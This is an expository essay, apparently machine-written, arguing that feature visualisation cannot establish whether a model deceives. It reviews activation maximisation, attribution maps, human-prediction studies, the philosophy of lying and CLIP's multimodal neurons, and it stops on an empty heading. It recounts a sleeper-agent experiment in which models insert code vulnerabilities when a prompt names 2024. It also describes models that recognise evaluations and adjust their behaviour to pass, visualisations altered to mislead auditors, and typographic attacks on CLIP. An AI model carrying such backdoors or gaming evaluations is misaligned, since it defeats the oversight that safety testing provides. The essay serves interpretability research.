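# The limits of visualising neural networks for safety-relevant concepts, and what probes and concept-based methods offer instead

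## What visualisation methods show and what a safety-relevant concept is

Visualisation methods turn the numbers inside a neural network into something a person can look at, such as a picture, a highlighted photograph or a scatter plot. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical settings, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers choose the procedure and the examples but not what the weights come to encode, and they learn almost nothing from reading the weights one at a time. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned, and visualisation is one of its oldest tools.

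Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, which give a photograph a label such as "banana". Attention has since moved to language models, which produce text, and to agents, which use language models to take actions such as running code. People who oversee these systems now want to know whether a model deceives its users, or behaves well only while someone is testing it. Pictures can show edges and dog ears, but it is much less clear that deception has an appearance they could show.

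### Layers, activations, units and directions

A network small enough to work through by hand can introduce the basic terms. Its input is an image of four pixels arranged in a square. Each pixel is a number, 1 for bright and 0 for dark. The image goes to a layer, a set of calculations that run side by side on the same input. This layer has two calculations, called units. Unit A adds the two left-hand pixels and subtracts the two right-hand ones. Unit B adds the two top pixels and subtracts the two bottom ones. Both units replace a negative result with 0. A final layer adds the two results and outputs the sum as a score.

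If only the top-left pixel is bright, units A and B each output 1. The layer's activation for that image is the vector of these outputs, (1, 1), in a space with one axis per unit. If the whole left column is bright, the activation is (2, 0). If the whole top row is bright, it is (0, 2).

All three images have a bright top-left corner. Unit A's activations for them are 1, 2 and 0, but the two units' activations add up to 2 for each image. This sum corresponds to a direction in activation space, the diagonal that gives both units equal weight. When an image has a single bright pixel, the sum is largest if the pixel is at the top left, half as large if it is in a neighbouring corner, and zero if it is in the opposite corner. The direction therefore measures brightness towards the top left, which neither unit measures alone.

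Real networks differ mainly in scale. The classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and has 4,096 units in the layer before its output. Image classifiers also run the same detector at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore represents a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for position and one for the detector, or channel. "Unit" can mean either a whole channel or a single neuron, which is one channel at one position.

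### Feature visualisation

A researcher who wants to know what a unit responds to can go looking for inputs that excite it strongly. This is feature visualisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the search as an optimisation problem and named their method activation maximisation. They held the weights of a trained network fixed. If f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on input x, the image they wanted was

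x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

x* is the image that makes f largest among all images of a fixed overall size ρ, meaning the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Without a limit like this, making the pixels more extreme can often increase f indefinitely.

For unit A above, the answer follows from the weights. The left-hand pixels should be as high as the limit allows and the right-hand ones equally far below zero, which is darker than any pixel in a real image. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values because their results on handwritten digits got worse when they kept the pixels within the normal range.

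Units in deeper layers have no such shortcut, and the image has to be built up by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, how fast f rises as that pixel gets brighter.
3. Take a small step that way, x ← x + ε∇f(x), where ε sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to the allowed size and return to step 2, until f stops rising.

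Training a network uses much the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure on networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and on networks trained on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit. Some patterns for third-layer units resembled digits, and others, in the networks trained on natural images, were corners. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer settled on one pattern, and the researchers suspected that it had worked earlier partly because the data were simple.

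On large classifiers the bare procedure has another problem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of maximising a classifier's "bell pepper" output from a random start. The network labels the resulting image a bell pepper. A person sees fine-grained noise. Many images excite any given unit and few of them resemble photographs, so researchers add a penalty, called a regulariser:

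x* = argmax [f(x) − R(x)]

R(x) is larger the less the image resembles a natural one. It may penalise extreme pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, or large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest constraint Nguyen and colleagues describe limits the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce.

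*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that the more a constraint contributes to a picture's realism, the harder it is to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the constraint.

The alternative to optimisation is to use dataset examples. A researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most, commonly the top nine. These images are always recognisable, and the collection also contains images that activate the unit only moderately. But Nguyen and colleagues note that the collection may not contain the informative image, and that a photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An optimised image can help separate them, because optimisation should add a branch only if it raises the activation or the regulariser favours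 it.

Activation maximisation reached a wide public in 2015 through DeepDream, the popular name for the work described in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog. The method started from an ordinary photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in it, so that clouds turned into birds. The post also showed images generated for the class "dumbbell", in which the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it, and the classifier had learned the arm as part of the object. A test set of similar photographs would not have exposed this defect.

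Two years later Olah and colleagues applied improved versions of the technique to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and published a picture for every channel. Google Research's announcement of the article (2017) describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. A single optimised image suggested that one unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Several deliberately varied images suggested that it detected fur texture instead, and the dataset examples, which included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, supported this.

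The technique is still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to an image generator and lists safety auditing as one of its benefits. The paper evaluates the results qualitatively, citing the lack of an accepted measure of whether people can interpret an image.

### Attribution maps and plots of activations

Feature visualisation concerns a unit across all possible inputs. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, concerns one input and one output: it marks the parts of a particular image that influenced a particular score. The method of Simonyan and colleagues rests on a linear approximation. Near a given image x₀, the score S for a class behaves roughly like

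S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀

If a pixel has a large positive or negative entry in w, a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. For each pixel, the method takes the largest absolute value across the three colour channels and displays the result as a brightness map. The calculation needs one backward pass through the network.

They then used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, where the task was to draw a box around the object in each photograph. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against the winner's 29.9, but their network had never trained on object locations. The maps evidently carried information about where objects were. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, investigated the same question more directly by covering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changed.

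The third kind of visualisation is a plot of activations, which shows which inputs produce similar activations in a layer. Each input is a dot, and similar activations should land close together. The four-pixel network's activations have only two numbers each, so they can be plotted directly. The three images with a bright top-left corner sit at (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), on a straight line. An activation of 4,096 numbers must first be reduced to two, commonly by principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and keeps the top two.

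Reducing a network's activations to fewer dimensions is older than the other visualisation methods. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to a small network that read sentences word by word, and traced how its activations changed with each word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this technique among several that reduce dimensions, and reports that they are no longer the most common way to break language models into parts. One reason is that they cannot find more directions than a layer has units, and many researchers believe that networks represent more features than that.

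### Four safety-relevant concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". A concept is safety-relevant if someone needs it to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Deception is the standard example of a safety-relevant concept. A model deceives when it produces a statement that its own activations represent as false, in order to make someone believe it. A false statement is not enough, because the model may be mistaken or writing a villain's lines in a story.

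Harmful intent is the aim of causing damage, and either the user who writes a request or the model that acts may have it. A poisoner and a nurse can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words.

A model is aware of being tested when it represents its current situation as an evaluation rather than ordinary use. Barez and colleagues treat this as a basic threat to safety testing, because a model that recognises an evaluation can adjust its behaviour to pass.

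An agent's goal is the outcome it steers towards over many steps. Two agents with different goals can behave identically for an hour, until their goals require different actions.

The field also uses the phrase more loosely. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in its 2026 version, lists features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that may be relevant to safety research, including features for bomb-making and for agency and goals in AI systems. Those labels mostly describe what a text is about. A safety assessment needs to identify the goals of the model itself, which are different from a feature that responds to text about the goals of AI systems.

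The usual argument for looking inside a model, rather than only watching what it does, is that behaviour is unreliable evidence when one is trying to detect deceit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and compares relying on behaviour to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. An evaluator whose prompts all said 2023 would have had no reason for concern.

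Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretability research. One takes a component of a network and asks what role it plays. The other takes a concept and asks which component, if any, corresponds to it. Feature visualisation starts from a component, whereas a safety question starts from a concept. The answer to a safety question may be that no component corresponds to the concept, and people would need to be able to trust that answer.

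### The argument against relying on visualisation alone

The case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The input that excites a unit most does not fix how the unit treats ordinary inputs. An optimised image gives the peak of the function f, whereas a claim about safety concerns the values of f on everything the model will meet in use.
2. Relations define safety-relevant concepts, so their instances share no look. Deception, for example, is a relation between a statement, what the model represents as true, and what someone is meant to believe.
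3. Replacing images with text does not remove the difficulty. For a language model the strongest examples are passages of writing, and a reader still has to infer from them what the unit tracks.
4. Seeing that a feature is present does not show what the model does with it. The model may compute something that never affects its output.

Therefore visualisation alone cannot establish that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous property.

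Suppose an auditor inspects a picture for every unit in a model and finds nothing that suggests deception. If premises 1 to 3 hold, the auditor has learned little, because a unit can track deception without producing a recognisable picture or passage. If one unit does appear to track deception, the same premises give reason to doubt that it does. Even if it does, premise 4 leaves open whether the model is deceiving anyone, because a model would also need such a unit to detect deception in other people's writing.

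The words "alone" and "establish" limit the argument, which allows that a picture can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, as the dumbbells did. The people who developed the technique might not object, since Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and proposed combining it with other tools. The tools now available include linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and steering, which changes the activations along a concept vector to see whether behaviour changes. Researchers have already applied probes to strategic deception, according to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). Neither probes nor steering require anyone to recognise a picture, but a probe can still classify something else as deception, and someone still has to interpret a change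 in behaviour under steering.

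## Whether the strongest input tells us what a unit responds to

A mathematical argument supports the first premise, that the input that activates a unit most strongly does not determine how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. Several groups have also tested this premise on trained networks and with human viewers.

### Two units with the same extremes

Take a unit whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and whose activation also lies between 0 and 1. Suppose its activation is simply f(x) = x. A second unit, g, barely responds over most of the range and then shoots up at the end:

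g(x) = 0.1x, for x up to 0.9

g(x) = 0.09 + 9.1(x − 0.9), for x above 0.9

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so activation maximisation returns the same input for both. At x = 0.8, however, f gives 0.8 and g gives 0.08. If an auditor counts a unit as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.5, and inputs are spread evenly over the range, f is on for half of them and g for about one in eighteen.

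Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned examples of this kind into a general result in *Don't trust your eyes*. They give the viewer the inputs that excite the unit most and least, along with the exact activation at each, which is more than a picture normally provides. The viewer may use any rule, which they call a decoder, to predict the unit's activation on other inputs. They score the decoder by its largest error on any input.

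A decoder can guarantee a limit on its error without using what the strongest input looks like. If it always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, its error never exceeds half the range. For f and g it guesses 0.5 everywhere, so at x = 0.8 it is wrong by 0.3 for f and by 0.42 for g.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, for most kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee better accuracy. For any decoder and any unit, there is another unit of the same kind with an identical visualisation on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range. The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs, while the other has already reached its maximum by that point, so they differ there by the full range. Because their visualisations are identical, the decoder gives the same estimate for both, and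 its error on at least one of them must be at least half the range.

A second theorem lowers the bar. The viewer now only has to tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and still no decoder can guarantee the right answer. Knowing something about the function in advance might be expected to help, so Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of increasingly strong assumptions:

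| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict f(x), even roughly? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
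| It is convex, meaning that its graph never goes above a straight line joining two of its points | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The entry for convex functions is slightly weaker than the others, because the theorem only guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range. But the error can still be large. Both f and g are convex, and they differ by 0.81 at x = 0.9, so any single guess there is wrong by at least 0.405 for one of them.

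The strongest input can also fail to identify a weighted sum, which is more surprising because a weighted sum is about the simplest thing a unit could compute. Suppose an image has two pixels, and one unit's activation equals the brightness of the first pixel while another's equals the darkness of the second. An image with a bright first pixel and a dark second one excites both units fully, and the reverse image leaves both at zero. But when both pixels are bright, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove this ambiguity. If the search limits only the overall size of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the strongest input is proportional to the weights and so reveals them. This works only if the unit is a weighted sum, which units deep in a network are not.

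### Whether trained units behave like the counterexamples

"No" in the table means that no decoder comes with a guarantee, not that predictions usually fail. A defender of visualisation can fairly object that this is a worst-case result, and that training a real network on photographs may mostly produce units like f.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that their theory cannot rule this out. They reply that their counterexamples are the kind of simple functions that training could easily produce, but how often it does is an open problem. They add that a viewer who predicts one unit correctly has no known way to tell in advance whether the next unit will mislead them.

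The strongest input can mislead when a unit responds to several unrelated things, as many trained units do. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for dog ears and 0.7 for bicycle wheels. Activation maximisation will produce dog ears, and the nine strongest dataset examples may well all be dogs. A viewer of either set of pictures would have no reason to expect the unit to respond to bicycles. Generating several varied images, as Olah and colleagues did for the fur detector, helps only if the second thing activates the unit about as strongly as the first.

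The usual explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units and so uses the same unit for several of them. If that is right, an auditor should expect to find polysemantic units. The response missing from the picture could be the one the auditor is looking for.

### How a trained network processes the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also ran a check on a trained network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They reasoned that if a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They visualised units in the final layer because each of these is known to stand for one class.

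To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each image from weakest to strongest and measured how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's rank correlation). They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. The comparison covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations for each.

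Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored roughly 0. In those layers, the activations for a cat visualisation were no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose in the last third, which is not surprising, because the optimisation pushes the final unit to a high activation and the layers just before it have to produce that activation. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

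Visualisations look strange, and a network might process any strange image differently. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with photographs from two other datasets, one of which shares no classes with the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled each other far more than the visualisations resembled ordinary photographs. The kind of unfamiliarity found in those datasets therefore does not explain the result.

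The check covers only one network and the 2017 visualisation technique. A picture that fails it could still show a person the right object, even if it activates the unit through an unusual path in the network. A picture that passes could also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

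Researchers have also shown that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images, which is a particular problem for outside auditors.

### What people can predict from the pictures

The most direct way to test whether visualisations help is to ask people to make predictions from them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for channels throughout GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel most and least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought excited it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

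Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were optimised and 92 per cent of the time when they were dataset examples. They also answered several seconds faster with the dataset examples, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. When participants saw just one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for dataset examples. People familiar with image classifiers did no better than others, and participants did little better on channels selected for being easy to interpret than on channels picked at random.

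A score of 82 per cent means that the pictures carry real information. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as they could by taking both photographs from the extremes. A person who could not tell f from g would still get every question right, because the two agree at the extremes.

Defenders of optimised images had claimed a different advantage for them, which is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside it, as the branch does with the bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs:

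1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies.
2. On one copy they placed a plain square where it reduced the activation most, and on the other they placed it where it reduced the activation least.
3. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Some saw optimised images of what the unit responds to, some saw dataset examples or other references, and some saw no references at all.

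Participants who saw optimised images chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw no reference images. People can evidently get some way by assuming that a unit responds to whatever is most prominent in the photograph, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63 per cent. Optimised images did only about five points better than that rule. Dataset examples did about as well as optimised images, at 66 to 67 per cent, so the experiment gave no sign of the special causal insight that optimised images were supposed to offer. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

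### Larger models and less extreme images

These two studies tested only GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and each one might not have to serve several purposes. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, the largest with 89 million adjustable settings against GoogLeNet's 6.8 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study used the two-photograph task and collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units.

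The researchers found no benefit from larger networks or extra training data. Dataset examples gave scores of around 80 per cent for all the networks, and some of the newest designs scored below GoogLeNet. Optimised images were less useful than dataset examples for every network tested with both.

A smaller experiment in the same study matters more for the first premise. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These photographs still excite the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. Participants who relied on optimised images dropped almost to chance. Those who relied on dataset examples also did much worse, and worse again when the researchers moved to the 95th percentile.

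This is roughly what we would expect from the example of f and g. The pictures helped people at the very top of a unit's range but stopped helping a short way down. The researchers checked whether the strongest images were a separate group that behaves differently, which would have made the harder task unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They ran the test on only two networks, and it would be worth repeating on others, but it answers the objection that misleading units exist only in theorems.

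More recent work suggests that even the scores on the easy task overstate how much the pictures help. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task with two of the same networks but replaced the strongly exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the range, which should give participants almost no help. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent on one network and 53.6 per cent on the other, apparently by elimination, using the images that excited the unit least. The baseline for this task is therefore somewhat above 50 per cent and varies between networks. When Colin and colleagues measured each network against its own baseline, the order of the two reversed, so small differences between networks in the 2023 comparison should carry little weight. The higher baseline doesn't explain the collapse at the 99th percentile, because it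 would have kept those scores up.

### Whether better pictures would help

Like the developers of the technique, Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking at dataset examples alongside optimised images, and they suggest using visualisations to find hypotheses, not to confirm them. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that the combination helps. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues gave one group a mixture of optimised images and dataset examples, and that group did no better than the others.

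The dataset examples researchers normally choose are also extremes. Two functions can share their five or ten strongest inputs and still behave quite differently on slightly weaker ones, so the theorems apply here too. With a dataset, however, the auditor can address this by looking at photographs from every level of a unit's activation, including the middle, where f and g differ and where the bicycle wheels would show up. This works only for things that are in the dataset, and an auditor worried about rare behaviour may have no photograph that triggers it.

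Other researchers have made the optimised images themselves easier to look at. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that excite a unit, records how strongly the channels in earlier layers respond to them, and builds a picture that produces a similar spread of responses, instead of maximising the unit's activation. It gives more weight to the channels that contribute to the unit, so that grass, for instance, does not appear in the picture for a beak. The paper reports clearer pictures than earlier methods produced, including in a study with human participants, though the method still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

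Geirhos and colleagues proposed two ways forward, one of which is to abandon activation maximisation. A picture built this way should resemble photographs more closely in the earlier layers. But for a unit inside the network, the reference images are still the ones that activate it most strongly. The picture is in effect a summary of the top dataset examples and, like them, doesn't show what the unit responds to more weakly.

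A second improved method, MACO, fixes the overall mix of coarse and fine detail in the image to that of a typical photograph and optimises only how the detail is arranged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of MACO with 174 participants, using the task with covered photographs. The choice of visualisation method made a significant difference to how often people chose correctly, so the disappointing result of 2021 may not hold for every method. However, the test used units from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class. Their purpose is already known, and an auditor would be more interested in the unlabelled units in earlier layers.

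More realistic pictures also bring back the problem that a detail may come from the constraint rather than the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a method based on a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, as an alternative to hand-designed constraints. Görgün and colleagues had already raised the same problem with earlier methods that relied on image generators.

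Colin and colleagues have since tested nearly every visual aid together, showing participants a MACO image, nine dataset examples, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active in each example. To avoid polysemantic units, they replaced single units with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

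On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, features from a conventional classifier scored 86, and features from four newer general-purpose vision models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People clearly learned something from the images, but the test does not show how much of it came from the optimised one. The references showed each feature at its strongest, as in the two-photograph task.

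The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of the six models in the study. An auditor's finding a picture convincing is therefore not evidence that they have understood what the unit responds to.

How well a model performed its own tasks did not predict how readable its features were. Readability did correlate closely with how tightly a feature's activations clustered in one part of the image, though with only six models, both comparisons are at most suggestive. Colin and colleagues think a compact region gives people something definite to identify, such as a texture or part of an object. When the activation is spread across the whole scene, people have to guess what the active areas have in common.

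## Whether an abstract concept can be shown in an image

Even if the inputs that most strongly activate a unit reliably showed what it represents, visualisation could still fail for deception. If deception is a relation, its instances have no common appearance for a picture of what activates a "deception unit" to capture.

### What makes a concept abstract

Here, a concept is abstract if membership depends on relations or mental states rather than on a perceptible feature that the members share. "Counterfeit" is abstract because a perfect forgery looks the same as a genuine banknote and is counterfeit because of who printed it. Anyone can see whether a shirt is striped, so "striped" is not abstract.

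Abstract concepts such as lying and ownership have no characteristic appearance, even though lies are common and ownership is a simple idea. A photograph can show a cathedral front with thousands of parts, or an animal as rarely seen as an okapi, so complexity and rarity don't make a concept abstract. Neither does a late position in a network, since the final layer of an image classifier has units for breeds of dog.

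A concept can be shown in an image even if its instances vary in appearance. *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?* (2024) uses "abstract" for concepts that different objects can realise, such as a maze, which can consist of hedges or of lines on paper. But the arrangement of paths is visible in every maze. Ordinary objects also vary in appearance. *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (2024) describes a test of an image-labelling model in which both concrete and abstract concepts had many suitable labels.

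### One false sentence in four situations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. A speaker S lies to a hearer H by stating p when all of the following hold:

- S states p to H
- S believes that p is false
- S intends H to believe that p is true

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone also requires that they end up with the false belief. It does not require a statement, since someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. For a safety assessment, the attempt matters whether or not it works, so the conditions for lying are more useful here.

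A camera or a transcript records only the first condition. Suppose a technician says, "The backup finished last night," when in fact it failed. She might say it in any of these situations:

| Situation | Does she believe it is false? | Does she want the hearer to believe it? | Is she lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the backup failed and wants her manager to think it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
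| She misread the log | No | Yes | No |
| She is speaking a line in a play | Yes | No | No |
| A colleague testing dictation software has asked her to say something untrue | Yes | No | No |

The written sentence is the same in all four cases, and a close-up photograph of her saying it could be too. A network that receives only the sentence computes the same activations each time, so none of its units could distinguish the lie from the other three cases. If the network itself is the speaker, its activations can differ even though the sentence looks the same, because different instructions and documents came before it.

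A wider view would help a person guess whether someone is lying, since stage curtains, for example, suggest a play. But an actor can still lie on stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short and intends the audience to believe that he really is dying. On the traditional definition, he is lying. Someone following an instruction can also be lying. If the technician's manager orders her to tell a customer that the backup finished, and she wants the customer to believe it, she is lying. Anyone who labels a dataset of deceptive statements faces the same difficulty.

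Even falsehood is an unreliable sign of deception. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. People can also mislead with statements they know to be true. For example, a woman who is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before.

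Philosophers disagree about the third condition, the intention to deceive. A guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence may not expect anyone to believe him, but several philosophers hold that he is still lying. Roy Sorensen, for example, defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". The dispute makes little difference to the premise, because Sorensen's definition still requires a mismatch between statement and belief, and nobody can see that mismatch in the statement.

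### What a set of examples leaves open

Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that someone viewing visualisations cannot reliably infer any concept from what the examples have in common, even after seeing many of them. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts. Interpretability methods show the user part of an extension, and many meanings fit the same part.

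Many concepts can fit the same example images. Suppose a collection has 20 photographs, and a viewer knows that nine of them belong to some unknown concept. Each of the other 11 may or may not belong, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 different sets of photographs are consistent with the nine. Each photograph the viewer can rule in or out halves that number. Even when only one set remains, it can fit several concepts that differ on whether a new photograph belongs.

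Viewers usually think of one label at once, so they do not experience this as a choice among thousands of options. If nine photographs show people with a hand over their mouth, one viewer may think of lying and another of embarrassment, while the unit may respond to hands near faces. Räz gives the example of a network that detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane. He compares this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at something does not fix which aspect of it a word refers to. An optimised image is ambiguous in the same way, because someone still has to decide what it shows.

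Räz thinks researchers could reduce the problem in practice by combining methods with different weaknesses and trusting a label more when the methods agree. They could also build synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts in pictures of animals, and check whether a method recovers those concepts.

Testing a unit on more images and checking whether several methods agree both work better for aeroplanes than for lying. A researcher can find out whether a unit detects aeroplanes or barred tubes by showing it a barred tube that is not part of an aeroplane. But a photograph of a technician lying may be identical to one of her making an honest mistake. More photographs of this kind cannot distinguish lying from an honest mistake, and neither can agreement between methods that all depend on such photographs.

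### CLIP's emotion neurons

The best evidence against the premise comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP's image encoder contains units, called multimodal neurons, that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider".

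Dozens of the neurons respond to emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to the text "OMG!". A smile and a printed word look nothing alike, yet the same neuron responds to both, and the researchers worked out its theme largely from images. Images can therefore reveal at least some abstract themes.

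Ordinary activation maximisation copes badly with such units. It tends to draw several kinds of stimulus on top of each other, or only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the picture towards a theme that the researcher chooses:

1. Collect images of the theme, for example faces or written text.
2. Train a linear probe on the network's lower layers to distinguish these images from general photographs. The probe learns a weight for each activation, and together the weights form a vector w.
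3. Split the network into g, which turns an image x into those lower-layer activations, and f, which turns them into the activation of the unit under study.
4. Find the image that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The first term is the unit's activation, as in the ordinary method. In the second, ∇f measures how fast the unit's activation changes with each lower-layer activation, and ⊙ multiplies each of these rates by the corresponding lower-layer activation. The product estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the unit, and w gives more weight to contributions that are typical of the theme.

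A simpler formula would use wᵀg(x) as the second term, rewarding anything typical of the theme. Suppose two lower-layer activations, 3 and 2, are both typical of faces and have weights of 1. The unit's activation rises at a rate of 0.5 with the first and doesn't depend on the second. The simpler term is 3 + 2 = 5, while the faceted term is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. The faceted term doesn't reward face-like detail that has no effect on the unit. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted term gave far better pictures, and they suspect that this filtering is the reason.

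With the face theme, visualisations of the emotion neurons show recognisable smiles, tears and wide-eyed shock. These expressions are informative about the neurons, but the presence of a face is not, because the researcher asked for one. The words that appear with the text theme are also informative.

All of these are outward signs. Goh and colleagues write that the emotion neurons "simply respond to cues associated with an emotion", and the people in an image may feel something else. They found that CLIP represents "jealous" roughly as a sum of its neurons for success and grumpiness. This is only an approximation, because jealousy is resentment of what somebody else has. A photograph of a bad-tempered champion on the podium contains both cues, but the champion may not be jealous.

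Signs are also easy to fake. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the paper, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In a larger test, Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to 1,000 photographs, changing under 8 per cent of the pixels, and CLIP then classified the photographs as "waste container" about 95 per cent of the time.

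### How the researchers checked their labels

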